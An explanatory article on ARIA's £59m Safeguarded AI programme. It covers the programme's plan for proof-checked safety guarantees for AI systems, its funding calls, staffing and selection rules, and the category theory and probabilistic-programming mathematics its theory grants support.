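# The expertise recruited by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

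## What is the Safeguarded AI programme, and how does it recruit?

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body created by Act of Parliament that pays outside scientists and engineers to attempt high-risk work. In its policy paper on ARIA, the UK government left the choice of programmes to the agency rather than ministers, and expected that most programmes might miss their aims.

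The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original goal was to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that a computer can check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current page, now describes the goal as a toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce software, control systems and models, together with proofs that they are correct. ARIA gives nearly all the programme's documents the same title, so they are easier to tell apart by purpose. Two theses, from 2024 and 2026, set out the plan, and a series of calls for proposals offered funding.

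### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", wrote the programme's original thesis as its first Programme Director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins with the two usual ways of testing a powerful AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a finite list of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. Either may expose a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about untested inputs. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions.

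Dalrymple proposed a gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system act only after its safety has been checked against a world model and a specification. A world model is a mathematical description of the part of reality in which the system acts, including what is uncertain about it. A specification is a formal statement of what must hold, for example that the probability of harm is below a stated limit. For a controller that balances an electricity grid, one of the uses Dalrymple had in mind, the world model would describe generation, demand and the lines between them, and the specification might cap the probability of a blackout in the next hour.

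Nobody knows the true probabilities exactly, so the programme's first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), sets a stricter standard. A world model defines a class of probabilistic models, and the bound on harm must hold for every model in the class.

The next step is to provide evidence that the system meets its specification. A proof certificate is data that lets a simple program check this, regardless of how the certificate was produced. A typical claim that Dalrymple wanted to certify is that if condition A holds of a system's state at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a stated range. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but an untrusted AI can do it because the program that checks the proof should be simple enough for people to verify by hand. Proof assistants such as Lean divide the work in the same way, with people or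 AI writing proofs and a small trusted program checking every step.

The programme's documents repeatedly use the broader terms "formal methods" and "guaranteed safe AI". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying how a system should behave and proving that it does. Guaranteed safe AI is an approach that aims to prove a bound on the chance that an AI system causes harm, relative to an explicit world model.

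Dalrymple planned to build the gatekeeper largely from frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, trained further for particular jobs. Some would help experts write world models and specifications, and others would search for certificates. Another would be trained in a loop to become a controller that a checker could verify. The design in ARIA's machine-learning call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), also includes a backup controller, which has stronger guarantees but performs less well and takes over when verification fails.

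### The areas and their change of number

The 2024 thesis had three technical areas (TAs), and Dalrymple intended each to answer a sceptic's claim. Scaffolding (TA1) addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. It covered theory (TA1.1), which was the design of languages for world models, specifications and certificates; the backend (TA1.2), which was the software to implement those languages; human-computer interfaces (TA1.3); and sociotechnical integration (TA1.4). Machine learning (TA2) addressed the claim that an AI system that provably meets a specification could never compete economically. Applications (TA3) addressed the claim that nobody would use such a system.

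ARIA says its sociotechnical area funds six teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy to connect specifications with public values and governance. For the original applications area, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) called for product developers and prospective users in sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare. ARIA left verified software out of that call because it believed AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable.

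In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area because Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to build to arrive soon by default (interview with ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, then rewrote the plan. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the £18m for machine learning went to scaffolding, which became Tooling and kept the number TA1. Applications, with cybersecurity as its first focus, moved from TA3 to TA2. "TA2" therefore means machine learning in documents from before May 2026 and applications in later ones. Sociotechnical work, which was TA2.4 in April 2024, had also changed number.

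### A first map of the skills

Dalrymple's thesis contains a chart that pairs methods with the mathematical objects they would help produce. It covers scaffolding and machine learning, and the size of each block roughly represents its expected cost. Dalrymple matched the methods to the objects as follows.

| Method | Area | World models and specifications | Neural networks | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
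| Category theory | Theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type-checking, version control, databases | Backend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interface design and user experience | Human-computer interfaces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine learning | Machine learning | World-modelling | Policy training | Coherent reasoning, safety guarantees |
| Social choice theory | Sociotechnical integration | Yes | Yes | No |

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Here it is useful for describing how separate models fit together. Type-checking automatically tests whether the parts of a program or model are of compatible kinds. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

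Dalrymple thought separate teams could mostly pursue the machine-learning tasks on their own. The mathematicians, database engineers and interface designers could not divide their work this way, because each group had to deal with world models, neural networks and certificates. They needed breadth as well as depth, which helps to explain why ARIA later emphasised collaboration between teams so heavily.

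The chart leaves out some of the expertise the programme wanted, though. It has no row for security engineering, which became central in 2026, or for knowledge of a particular industry. The label "category theory" is also too narrow for the theory area. In its theory call, ARIA welcomed work on probabilistic programming, temporal logics and several other subjects, and told applicants it did not expect any one Creator to know them all.

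### Recruitment by grant

Most of the programme's expertise comes from "Creators", ARIA's term for the people and teams it funds. A Creator can be an individual, a university group, a company or a charity. Besides the Programme Director, ARIA lists a core team of only four, two of them in operations and support.

The grants mostly pay for people's time. For theory, ARIA encouraged proposals that would take up most of a researcher's working week. It offered to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, or to let someone early in their career lead a project. In the tooling call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), it expected some winners to start hiring only after the award, so a grant might fund posts that were still vacant. Under the 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), most of each team's budget goes to two to four people and their computing. The team that attacks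 the others' software works under a commercial service contract instead of a grant.

Under ARIA's (2024) selection rules, the Programme Director does most of the choosing. Applicants normally start with a concept paper of at most three pages, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. The theory call skipped this stage. The Programme Director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, read each full proposal. The experts score it against the published criteria, but none of them can advance or reject an applicant. The final score is an overall judgement rather than an average. The Programme Director then proposes a portfolio, defends it at an internal meeting and may revise it there. The chief executive gives final approval. Programme Directors and reviewers with a conflict of interest must stand aside.

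Because the Programme Director is assembling a portfolio, ARIA expects proposals to "spike", or be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. A strong mathematician may lose to a less accomplished one whose problem fills a gap in the portfolio. The number of awards is therefore a poor measure of how many applicants could have done the work.

ARIA assessed proposals for the theory call against six criteria. Four concerned the project: its value to the programme, its difference from existing work elsewhere, the clarity of its plan and its handling of ethical and legal risks. A fifth, "intrinsic motivation", concerned the people. Under this criterion, ARIA looked for deep knowledge of the problem, advanced skills in the area and a drive to work on it, and favoured proposals that brought several disciplines together. The wording does not require a degree or a publication record. ARIA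 used the same criterion for social scientists in the sociotechnical call.

### Applicants from abroad

ARIA's sociotechnical call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives the fullest wording of the sixth criterion, benefit to the UK. Most applicants had to place more than half of a project's costs and staff time in the UK. A foreign team could meet the test by setting up operations in Britain and doing most of the work there within the life of the programme. Otherwise, it had to show that its project would increase the programme's net benefit to the UK. It could promise a direct benefit to the British economy or British science in proportion to the award, or supply a small but essential component with no comparably capable British alternative. ARIA would compare the team's proposal with the next best one from a UK applicant.

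The cybersecurity call keeps the threshold of one half and allows exceptions only for teams that are "uniquely qualified" and can make a strong case for the benefit to Britain. These rules make the award lists harder to interpret. British institutions could dominate a list simply because ARIA prefers them. A grant to a foreign team suggests that ARIA saw no equally good team in Britain, but ARIA could also have chosen the team because it promised direct economic benefit.

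### The people in charge

The Programme Director's background matters because so much is left to their judgement. ARIA (2025) reported more than 300 applicants in one recruitment round and said it was looking for independence of thought, adaptability and conviction. ARIA does not look for a standard academic career in the role.

Dalrymple fits that description. Before joining ARIA, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter, and spent five years on the idea of mathematical guarantees for AI. ARIA appointed Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, to work alongside him as Scientific Director for the machine-learning area. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years in charge and had become its technical advisor.

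Ammann had helped to run Safeguarded AI as its Technical Specialist since before it began. She had earlier worked to build up a research field, co-founding and leading the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, according to *Nora Ammann*, her profile page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Science and Technology Lead, Agustín Martínez Suñé, works at the intersection of formal verification and machine learning. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Buenos Aires and was a research associate at Oxford.

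Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026 and now gives final approval, is a specialist in formal methods. She had chaired computer science at Tufts University and directed an office of DARPA, the American defence research agency on which ARIA is modelled. SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* credits her with creating HACMS, a DARPA programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attack on real vehicles, including a helicopter. She also ran a DARPA programme on probabilistic programming, according to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*. In an interview with ARIA (2026), she described Safeguarded AI as "really close to my background". ARIA says it turned to cybersecurity because of the pace of AI progress, and its account does not link the decision to her arrival. However, both the 2026 thesis and the cybersecurity call cite HACMS as their precedent.

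### The calls and their budgets

ARIA's main funding rounds, with the budgets and award numbers it gave when it opened them, were these:

| Opened | Call, with its area number at the time | Budget | Awards expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | Theory (TA1.1), first phase | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 |
| 7 August 2024 | Applications (TA3), first phase | £5.4m | About 10 |
| 15 October 2024 | Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4), first phase | £3.4m | 2–6 |
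| 11 February 2025 | Tooling: backend and interfaces (TA1.2, TA1.3) | £14.2m | 3–6 |
| 2 April 2025 | Machine learning (TA2), planning phase | £1m | Up to 5 |
| June 2025 | Machine learning (TA2), main award; later cancelled | £18m | 1 |
| 20 May 2026 | Cybersecurity (new TA2) | £20m | 3–6 building teams, 1 attacking team |
| 4 September 2026 | Cybersecurity (new TA2), rolling applications | £2.5–3.5m per team | A small number |

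The rolling round had its first cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's public listing of the call. ARIA reviews these applications quarterly and may make no award in a given quarter. By the first cut-off, ARIA had already exceeded its own estimate, with £22m for eight cybersecurity projects.

ARIA had also tentatively planned second phases for theory (£1.9m), applications (a little over £8m) and sociotechnical work (£1m). These bring the original plan to about £57m. Machine learning would have taken a third of that, tooling a quarter and theory less than a tenth. Judging by the budget, the programme first meant to recruit machine-learning researchers above all.

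Ranking by number of awards nearly reverses the order. The theory budget averages roughly £220,000 to £350,000 per award, enough for one or two researchers and perhaps an assistant, while an average tooling award would be £2.4m to £4.7m, enough for a software team. Yet ARIA started with theory, because most of the thesis depended on whether that work made progress.

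## Why did the theory call want category theorists?

Scientists and engineers describe different systems in different mathematical languages. They write differential equations for quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature, to give their rates of change. They often use a Markov process for a system that jumps between states at random, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They may draw a Petri net for queues and shared resources, in which tokens sit in "places" and each event removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. Control software is written in a programming language. An AI system that balances an electricity grid has to deal with all of these, so a proof about the probability of a blackout has to cover them all.

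In the theory call, ARIA listed about twenty kinds of model that a single language should ideally represent, including large language models. It also wanted people to be able to join models of different kinds. One model might replace another when conditions change, such as when a grid switches from normal to emergency operation. Two models might run side by side and have to be consistent in whatever they share, or the behaviour of one might set the parameters of another. ARIA thought part of the difficulty was that modellers had split into groups that did not know each other's abstractions.

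Of the eleven themes on which ARIA invited proposals, seven come from category theory, although ARIA said it was open to other approaches.

### A framework instead of a list

In the 2024 thesis, ARIA sought a common language by asking for a "meta-ontology", rather than for software that supports a few good existing languages. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the relations they can have. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people can write many such lists. Ordinary differential equations are an example, because people can use them to describe voltages, rabbit populations and falling stones.

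Dalrymple took his reason from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that the world is endlessly complex, and that AI designers should build in general methods that can capture this complexity, not their own picture of it. For Safeguarded AI, the complexity includes every causal path by which an AI system might do harm in a particular job, and nobody could list those in advance for every industry. ARIA therefore did not want to assume that a system has finitely many states, or even finitely many dimensions. ARIA adds in the 2026 thesis that hard-coding any one modelling language would limit the toolkit's applications too early.

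In both the theory call and the 2026 thesis, ARIA compares its ambition with the relational model, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which is the basis of SQL databases. A relational database works the same way whether its tables describe patients or parcels. ARIA wanted something equally general for uncertain models of the world, so it needed people used to working at that level of abstraction.

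### Objects, arrows and diagrams

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, there must be a composite arrow from A to C. Every object also has an arrow to itself that changes nothing, and when three arrows form a chain, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is composed first. Wolchover (2026) uses chess as an example in a Quanta Magazine column, *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* The objects are legal positions and the arrows are moves (strictly, sequences of moves, since two moves in a row must also count as an arrow).

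The definition leaves out what the objects consist of. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, told Wolchover that a black king might as well be a saltshaker, because only its moves and captures matter. For a modeller, category theory is partly a way to keep track of what numbers mean. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who helped to start applied category theory, told her that when someone types "35" into conventional modelling software, the software doesn't record whether it means dollars, people or doses of a drug. If dollars and doses are different objects, nobody can compose an arrow that ends at one with an arrow that starts at the other.

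**String diagrams** are a way of drawing arrows that suits engineers. Each box stands for a process, and the wires entering and leaving it are its inputs and outputs. Boxes connected in a row are processes in series, and boxes side by side are processes in parallel. Mathematicians have proved that sliding the boxes around without cutting or reconnecting a wire doesn't change the process the diagram represents, so both people and computers can calculate with the diagrams.

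**Functorial semantics** links such pictures to their meaning. A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. In symbols, F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), where g∘f means "f, then g". For example, epidemiologists draw stock-and-flow diagrams, with boxes for susceptible and infected people and arrows for the flows between them. Each diagram translates into differential equations. If the translation is a functor, joining two diagrams and then translating gives the same equations as translating each diagram and then joining the results. A modeller can therefore work on the diagrams and rely on the translation to produce the right equations.

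**Double categories** let people compare systems as well as join them. A grid operator might replace a model of several thousand substations with a simpler model of ten regions and want to know that the simpler one is still sound. A double category has two kinds of arrow, usually drawn horizontally and vertically, and squares that show how they fit together. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) uses one kind of arrow for ways of wiring systems together and the other for maps between systems. The objects are interfaces, each consisting of everything through which a system and its surroundings can affect each other.

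Much of the practical value comes from the squares. If an engineer has simplified each part of a system, and the simplifications fit the wiring, a square gives a simplification of the whole. A trajectory also counts as a map between systems, from a clock into the system, though it doesn't look like a comparison at first. Category theorists had studied both joining and comparing for years, but Libkind and Myers found that each existing framework lacked something. One that Baez helped develop allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces. A later one, by Kenny Courser, removed that restriction but assumed that every interface divides into inputs and outputs, which suits a computer program better than two power lines that meet at a junction.

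### A lockdown on the power grid

ARIA used the effect of a lockdown on electricity demand in the 2024 thesis to explain why models from different fields should fit together. The example takes up half a sentence, but a simple version is easy to work through.

An epidemiologist starts with a Petri net that has three places, for susceptible, infected and recovered people. An infection removes one susceptible and one infected token and returns two infected ones. A recovery moves a token from infected to recovered. The epidemiologist then adds a rule that when infections pass some threshold, the government imposes a lockdown, which slows new infections.

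A power engineer models the grid with differential equations. The frequency of the current rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, and equipment starts to disconnect if it strays too far in either direction. The model takes demand as an input and does not include disease.

The epidemic model needs to pass only one number to the grid model, the severity of the lockdown, L, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The grid model takes demand in gigawatts as its input, so someone has to supply a formula that converts L to demand. If a full lockdown cuts demand by 15%, the formula might be D = (1 − 0.15L)D₀, where D₀ is normal demand at that hour. The grid engineer never has to see the number of infected people, and the epidemiologist can rebuild the epidemic model without telling the engineer, as long as the new version still produces L.

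L must refer to the same region, clock and definition of a lockdown in both models. If the epidemic model advances a day at a time and the grid model a second at a time, the modellers must also decide what value L takes within each day. Software can check that units and types match, but unless the teams have written their definitions down, it cannot detect that one team counts school closures as a lockdown and the other does not.

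The models are also of different kinds, and a Petri net cannot be joined directly to a differential equation. One solution is to translate the Petri net into differential equations for the average numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Modellers can use functorial semantics to determine when this translation is compatible with joining. However, averages leave out randomness, so the translation would not help to bound the probability of a blackout. A suitable common language has to include randomness, which is one reason ARIA also wanted specialists in probability.

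A composition theorem saves some work by deriving facts about a whole from facts about its parts and their wiring. Suppose a simplified epidemic model has 1,000 possible states and a simplified grid model has a million. The combined system has up to a billion states, and a direct check might have to cover them all. Instead, the engineer proves that the grid's frequency stays within its limits as long as demand never falls more than 20% below normal, and the epidemiologist proves that the lockdown never cuts demand by more than 15%. Since 15 is less than 20, the theorem implies that the combined system is safe, and the two teams have checked about a million states between them. If the epidemiologist revises the disease model, only the 15% figure needs a new proof.

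The drawback is that the engineer has to prove safety against every pattern of demand within the 20% limit, including sudden swings that no lockdown would cause, so a grid may fail this test and still be safe in practice. Libkind and Myers also acknowledge that it is not always possible to work out how a whole system behaves from its parts. They suggest deriving what one can from the parts and then studying how the whole differs from that. The programme also needs data and somebody who knows about electricity demand to judge whether 15% was the right figure, because no theorem can establish that.

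### Joining proofs of stability

ARIA has funded several projects in this kind of mathematics. According to its list of theory projects, David Jaz Myers leads *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI* at Topos Research UK, the British branch of an institute devoted to applied category theory. His team includes Sophie Libkind and David Spivak, one of the field's founders. Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, leads a companion project on specification languages, *Doubly Categorical Systems Logic*. The programme also includes alifib, which ARIA's online notebook describes as an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which diagrams are the programs that the computer checks and runs.

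The best example of the skill in use is Capucci and Myers's April 2026 paper, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants had asked whether one could build a safety proof for a whole system from safety proofs for its components. Capucci and Myers answer yes for some important kinds of system and safety property.

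Assume-guarantee reasoning is the method that the engineer and the epidemiologist used above. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it in the 1980s, so the idea is much older than the programme. Capucci and Myers begin with Moore machines, which have a state, an output that depends on the state, and a rule that updates the state after each input. To certify a machine, one proves two things:

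- if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe;
- if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

Capucci and Myers noticed that these two statements have the same shape as the machine's own update rule and output. A certified machine is therefore also a machine, in a category where every object carries a condition such as "this state is safe". The existing mathematics for wiring machines together can then also be used to combine their certificates. For a given wiring, one only has to check that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply what each part assumes, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole.

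This also works when the wiring forms a loop. Power cuts might close hospitals and make the epidemic worse, in which case each model's guarantee would depend on the other's. The reasoning isn't circular, because safe states at one step guarantee acceptable inputs at that step, and those inputs guarantee safe states at the next, so a system that starts out safe stays safe.

The paper's main new result concerns differential equations. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere. If the number keeps falling as the system runs, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the system settles, and nobody has to solve its equations to know this. A grid also suffers disturbances from outside, so engineers use a weaker condition. The rate of change of the Lyapunov function φ must satisfy

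dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

where α(a) measures the size of the disturbance a, and κ(φ) is a pull towards rest that strengthens as φ grows. A system that satisfies this condition near its resting point is "locally input-to-state stable". Small disturbances move it only a little, and it recovers when they stop.

Capucci and Myers rewrite this condition as an assume-guarantee certificate that uses numbers and inequalities instead of true and false. They can then combine certificates for different systems. Each certificate has an allowance, called "slack", and the slacks add up as systems are combined. The combined certificate proves stability only if the total slack is not too large and the assumption about the outside world depends on the outside input alone.

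A small calculation shows what the slack does. Suppose two systems in a chain satisfy dφ₁/dt ≤ α₁ − φ₁ and dφ₂/dt ≤ α₂ − φ₂, and the upstream system disturbs the downstream one by at most k times φ₁, so that α₂ ≤ kφ₁. Adding the two conditions gives

d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt ≤ α₁ − (1 − k)φ₁ − φ₂

If k is less than 1, both of the last terms reduce the sum, and φ₁ + φ₂ is a Lyapunov function for the chain. If k is 1 or more, this argument fails, but the chain is still stable, and one can prove it by multiplying φ₁ by any number larger than k before adding. So even with the composition rule, somebody (or some AI) still needs to know how to choose a good certificate.

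Capucci and Myers do not explain how to find a Lyapunov function for each component. They illustrate their result with systems in a chain, for which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag had already established stability. They leave practical software to later work and do not test the method on a real grid or aircraft. The Lyapunov result covers equations without randomness, whereas the programme aims for bounds on probabilities. The framework as a whole covers only the property of remaining in safe states, not requirements that unfold over time, such as that an operator eventually answers every alarm. Capucci and Myers hope to cover both probability bounds and these requirements with supermartingale certificates, which do a similar job to Lyapunov functions for random processes.

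Capucci and Myers prove a general theorem about certified machines, but their Lyapunov certificates do not fit it. They had to build that case separately in an appendix, though the result has the same form as the general theory. If other kinds of certificate turn out to be similar, the programme will need category theorists to set up the framework at the start and again for each new kind.

### Does the abstraction pay?

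Many people doubt that mathematics this general is worth the trouble. Wolchover writes that "skepticism abounds", and Capucci told her that applied category theorists are underdogs whom "nobody likes", though he added that this was only partly true. She names no critic from outside the field, and the most specific doubts in her column come from applied category theorists.

Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology, who also works on Safeguarded AI, said that category theorists usually tell modellers their model would be better if they rebuilt it from first principles, and the modellers ask how long that would take. The benefits come long after the work. Baez had hoped to apply category theory to the climate, but he and others told Wolchover that the field has no foothold there. Climate models already work well enough, even though scientists have joined their parts without much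 mathematical rigour.

Epidemiology has been a fairer test because the category theorists had a willing partner there. Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response, was frustrated that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. He, Baez and others built StockFlow, a package for joining stock-and-flow diagrams. Several years later, it has not spread among epidemiologists, although Osgood teaches it to his students. Leinster, who regards it as serious work, said only that it "could be used".

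Applied category theorists reply that the investment will prove worthwhile as systems become larger and more interconnected and AI does more to run them. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) guessed that ARIA chose category theory because software based on general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci replied below the post that much of the programme's modelling work combines things that already exist, such as model checking and probabilistic languages, and that the new part is doing all of it at once. This claim is more modest than ARIA's comparison with Codd and easier to defend.

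The reply is also stronger for Safeguarded AI than for climate science. A climate model can give useful forecasts even if the connections between its parts are loosely defined, because scientists can compare the forecasts with the weather. A proof that a grid is safe has no such check, and it fails if nobody has defined exactly what passes between two models. AI may also reduce the burden that Hadzihasanovic described. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of its languages, and an agent can rebuild a model without taking up months of a scientist's time. These points show that somebody has to define precisely how the models connect, but not that the languages must come from category theory.

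Baez decided not to join the programme, although it uses some of his mathematics, because he had long been reluctant to work on anything connected with AI. He had no idea how successful the programme would be.

Integrating many abstract theories proved a large task even for specialists. Myers was originally supposed to integrate the formalisms of many separate teams. Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025) that Dalrymple had separated all but a few of those teams from the main project and let them pursue their own ideas. The main project kept three parts: software for programming with categorical concepts, Myers and Libkind's theory of systems, and a set of example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of how it all works by September 2026. Baez apologised in advance for any mistakes in his description.

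In May 2026, after the change of plan, ARIA still described "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as its bet. It argues that Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of computer programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one foundation can support them all.

The programme has also backed one particular language for modelling real systems, though. In September 2026, ARIA wrote in its notebook that it was investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. Each token carries data, such as the level of liquid in a tank. Differential equations change the data over time, and chance affects both the data and the timing of events. A framework is no use to an engineer until it contains at least one good language, though backing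 one may resemble the hard-coding that ARIA warned against. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA had already asked theorists how to make such nets joinable.

In one of the notebook's examples, a company delivers liquid nitrogen to a factory. In one version of the model, the company sends a tanker each time the factory has used eight units. Some nitrogen also evaporates, so the tank can run dry before the count reaches eight. The company then sends no tanker, and the factory never restarts. An ordinary Petri net is enough to find this fault. Category theory becomes useful for joining the nitrogen model to another team's model of the roads or the power supply.

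## Why did it want specialists in probabilistic programming and uncertainty?

An ordinary Petri net can show that the factory's nitrogen tank may run dry, but not how often. Safeguarded AI's specifications are mostly limits on how often something happens, so its languages had to represent probabilities. In the theory call, ARIA invited work on generalisations of probabilistic programming and on imprecise probability, which deals with probabilities that aren't known exactly.

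### What a probabilistic program means

A probabilistic program is an ordinary computer program with two extra kinds of instruction. One draws a value at random, for example by flipping a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The other conditions on data, which means discarding every run that disagrees with an observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

A system might have a stress level that runs from 0 to 10, where 0 is a safe shutdown, 10 is a failure, and both are final. The system starts at level 2. At each step the level rises by 1 with probability p and otherwise falls by 1. A program for this needs only a loop, a coin flip and a test for 0 or 10. If an engineer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3, the program can start by picking one of them at random. If the engineer then sees the level rise at the first step and adds that observation to the program, the probability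 that p is 0.3 goes up from 0.5 to 0.6, because 0.3 is 60% of 0.2 + 0.3.

Statisticians use probabilistic programming languages to fit models to data. They have to choose sensible starting assumptions, judge whether the computer has drawn enough samples, and notice when a model fits badly. Formal semantics, a different skill, involves assigning each program a mathematical object, here usually a probability distribution, so that people can prove facts about the program without running it. Statisticians can tolerate a language with a few undefined features because they can compare the results with data, but checking a proof requires a more complete definition. For example, if an AI simplifies a world model before searching for a proof, somebody must already have shown that this kind of simplification never changes the probabilities.

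This is hard partly because programmers treat functions as values, so a modeller might want to draw a whole demand curve at random. Textbook probability theory starts by fixing which sets of outcomes have a probability. Mathematicians have known since 1961 that this approach does not extend properly to spaces of functions, according to *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018). Ohad Kammar and Sam Staton, who both later won theory grants, and two colleagues introduced a replacement called quasi-Borel spaces in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (2017). A quasi-Borel space is defined by specifying which ways of turning a random real number into an element of the space are allowed, and this works for functions too. For the spaces that statisticians normally use, it gives the same probability theory as the textbook approach, according to *Probabilistic Programming Semantics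 for Name Generation* (2020).

Conditioning on exact observations is also difficult. If temperature varies continuously, the probability that it is exactly 20.13 degrees is zero, so the school formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Researchers were still working on this problem in October 2026. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives an explicit version of Bayes' rule for exact observations. It follows each path through a program separately, and shows that simply adding the paths' reference measures can produce a measure for which densities are hard to compute.

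### The models on ARIA's list

Most of the models that ARIA wanted its common language to cover involve chance:

| Family | What it describes | ARIA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Markov processes | Random moves between states | Discrete-time and continuous-time chains, decision processes |
| Games | Several decision-makers under uncertainty | Stochastic games, open games, mean-field games |
| Random differential equations | Smooth change with noise or sudden jumps | Stochastic, random and jump-diffusion equations |
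| Stochastic hybrid systems | Smooth change combined with random switches | Generalised stochastic hybrid systems |
| Graphical models | Which variables depend on which | Bayesian networks, causal models, factor graphs |
| Probabilistic programs | Any random process that one can program | Functional programs, logic programs |
| Score-based generative models | Data produced by gradually removing noise | Diffusion models |

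ARIA listed large language models under probabilistic programs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The program is a short loop that calls a very large function. Computer scientists call it "corecursive" because it produces its output piece by piece, with no fixed end.

In its 2024 thesis, ARIA required the modelling language to express neural networks too, because a specification may mention an AI controller and its surroundings in the same sentence. Writing a language model as a program does not make it practical to analyse, though. ARIA said in the call that it cared more about short descriptions than fast computation. It hoped the language could handle a network with 100 million parameters, which is tiny compared with frontier models.

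### Known chances and unknown ones

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses this urn, which comes from Ellsberg's paradox, to introduce the difference between known chance and ignorance about which chances apply. Such ignorance is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single probability distribution can justify this preference, because green and blue have a combined probability of 2/3, so one of them must be at least as likely as red.

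ARIA argued in the thesis that many spaces of possibilities have no natural notion of "equally likely", even if one could treat every mix of green and blue as equally likely. It therefore wanted a language that could express both kinds of uncertainty, and also "partiality", where a process may never produce a result.

In the call, ARIA described credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining the two. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if P and Q belong to the set, so does every mixture rP + (1 − r)Q with r between 0 and 1. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so there is always a worst case to find. For a credal set K and a limit ε, the safety guarantee is

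P(harm) ≤ ε for every P in K

The chance of harm under a mixture of P and Q lies between the chances under P and Q. If K has finitely many corners, checking the corners is enough.

The stress level shows what the guarantee demands. Let h(i) be the probability of failure from level i. Looking one step ahead gives

h(i) = p·h(i + 1) + (1 − p)·h(i − 1), with h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1

and when p is not 0.5 the solution is

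h(i) = (rⁱ − 1)/(r¹⁰ − 1), where r = (1 − p)/p

The probability of failure from level 2 is about 1 in 1,100 when p = 0.3 and about 1 in 70,000 when p = 0.2.

Now suppose the engineer knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and may change at every step, perhaps with the weather. It can change in infinitely many ways, but the worst case is p = 0.3 throughout, because a higher level always means a higher chance of failure, and so a larger p is worse whatever the current level. A proof certificate can record this argument. The guarantee must therefore use 0.00093, even if p is 0.2 nearly all the time.

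If p is fixed and the engineer averages over 0.2 and 0.3 with equal weight, the chance of failure comes out at about 0.00047. A specification with a limit of 0.0005 would accept the system, although its chance of failure is almost twice the limit if p is 0.3. ARIA thought that relying on a single probability distribution showed too little humility about what people know, so its bound on harm has to hold for a whole class of models, an idea it took from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing.

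The most dangerous value in a range of probabilities is not always the highest. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a robot that needs two successful moves to cross a road, where each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After two moves, the chance that it has crossed is between 0.36 and 0.81. The chance that it is stuck in the middle is between 0.18 and 0.48, and is highest when both moves are least likely to succeed. In larger models the worst combination of probabilities can be hard to find, which is one reason to employ specialists.

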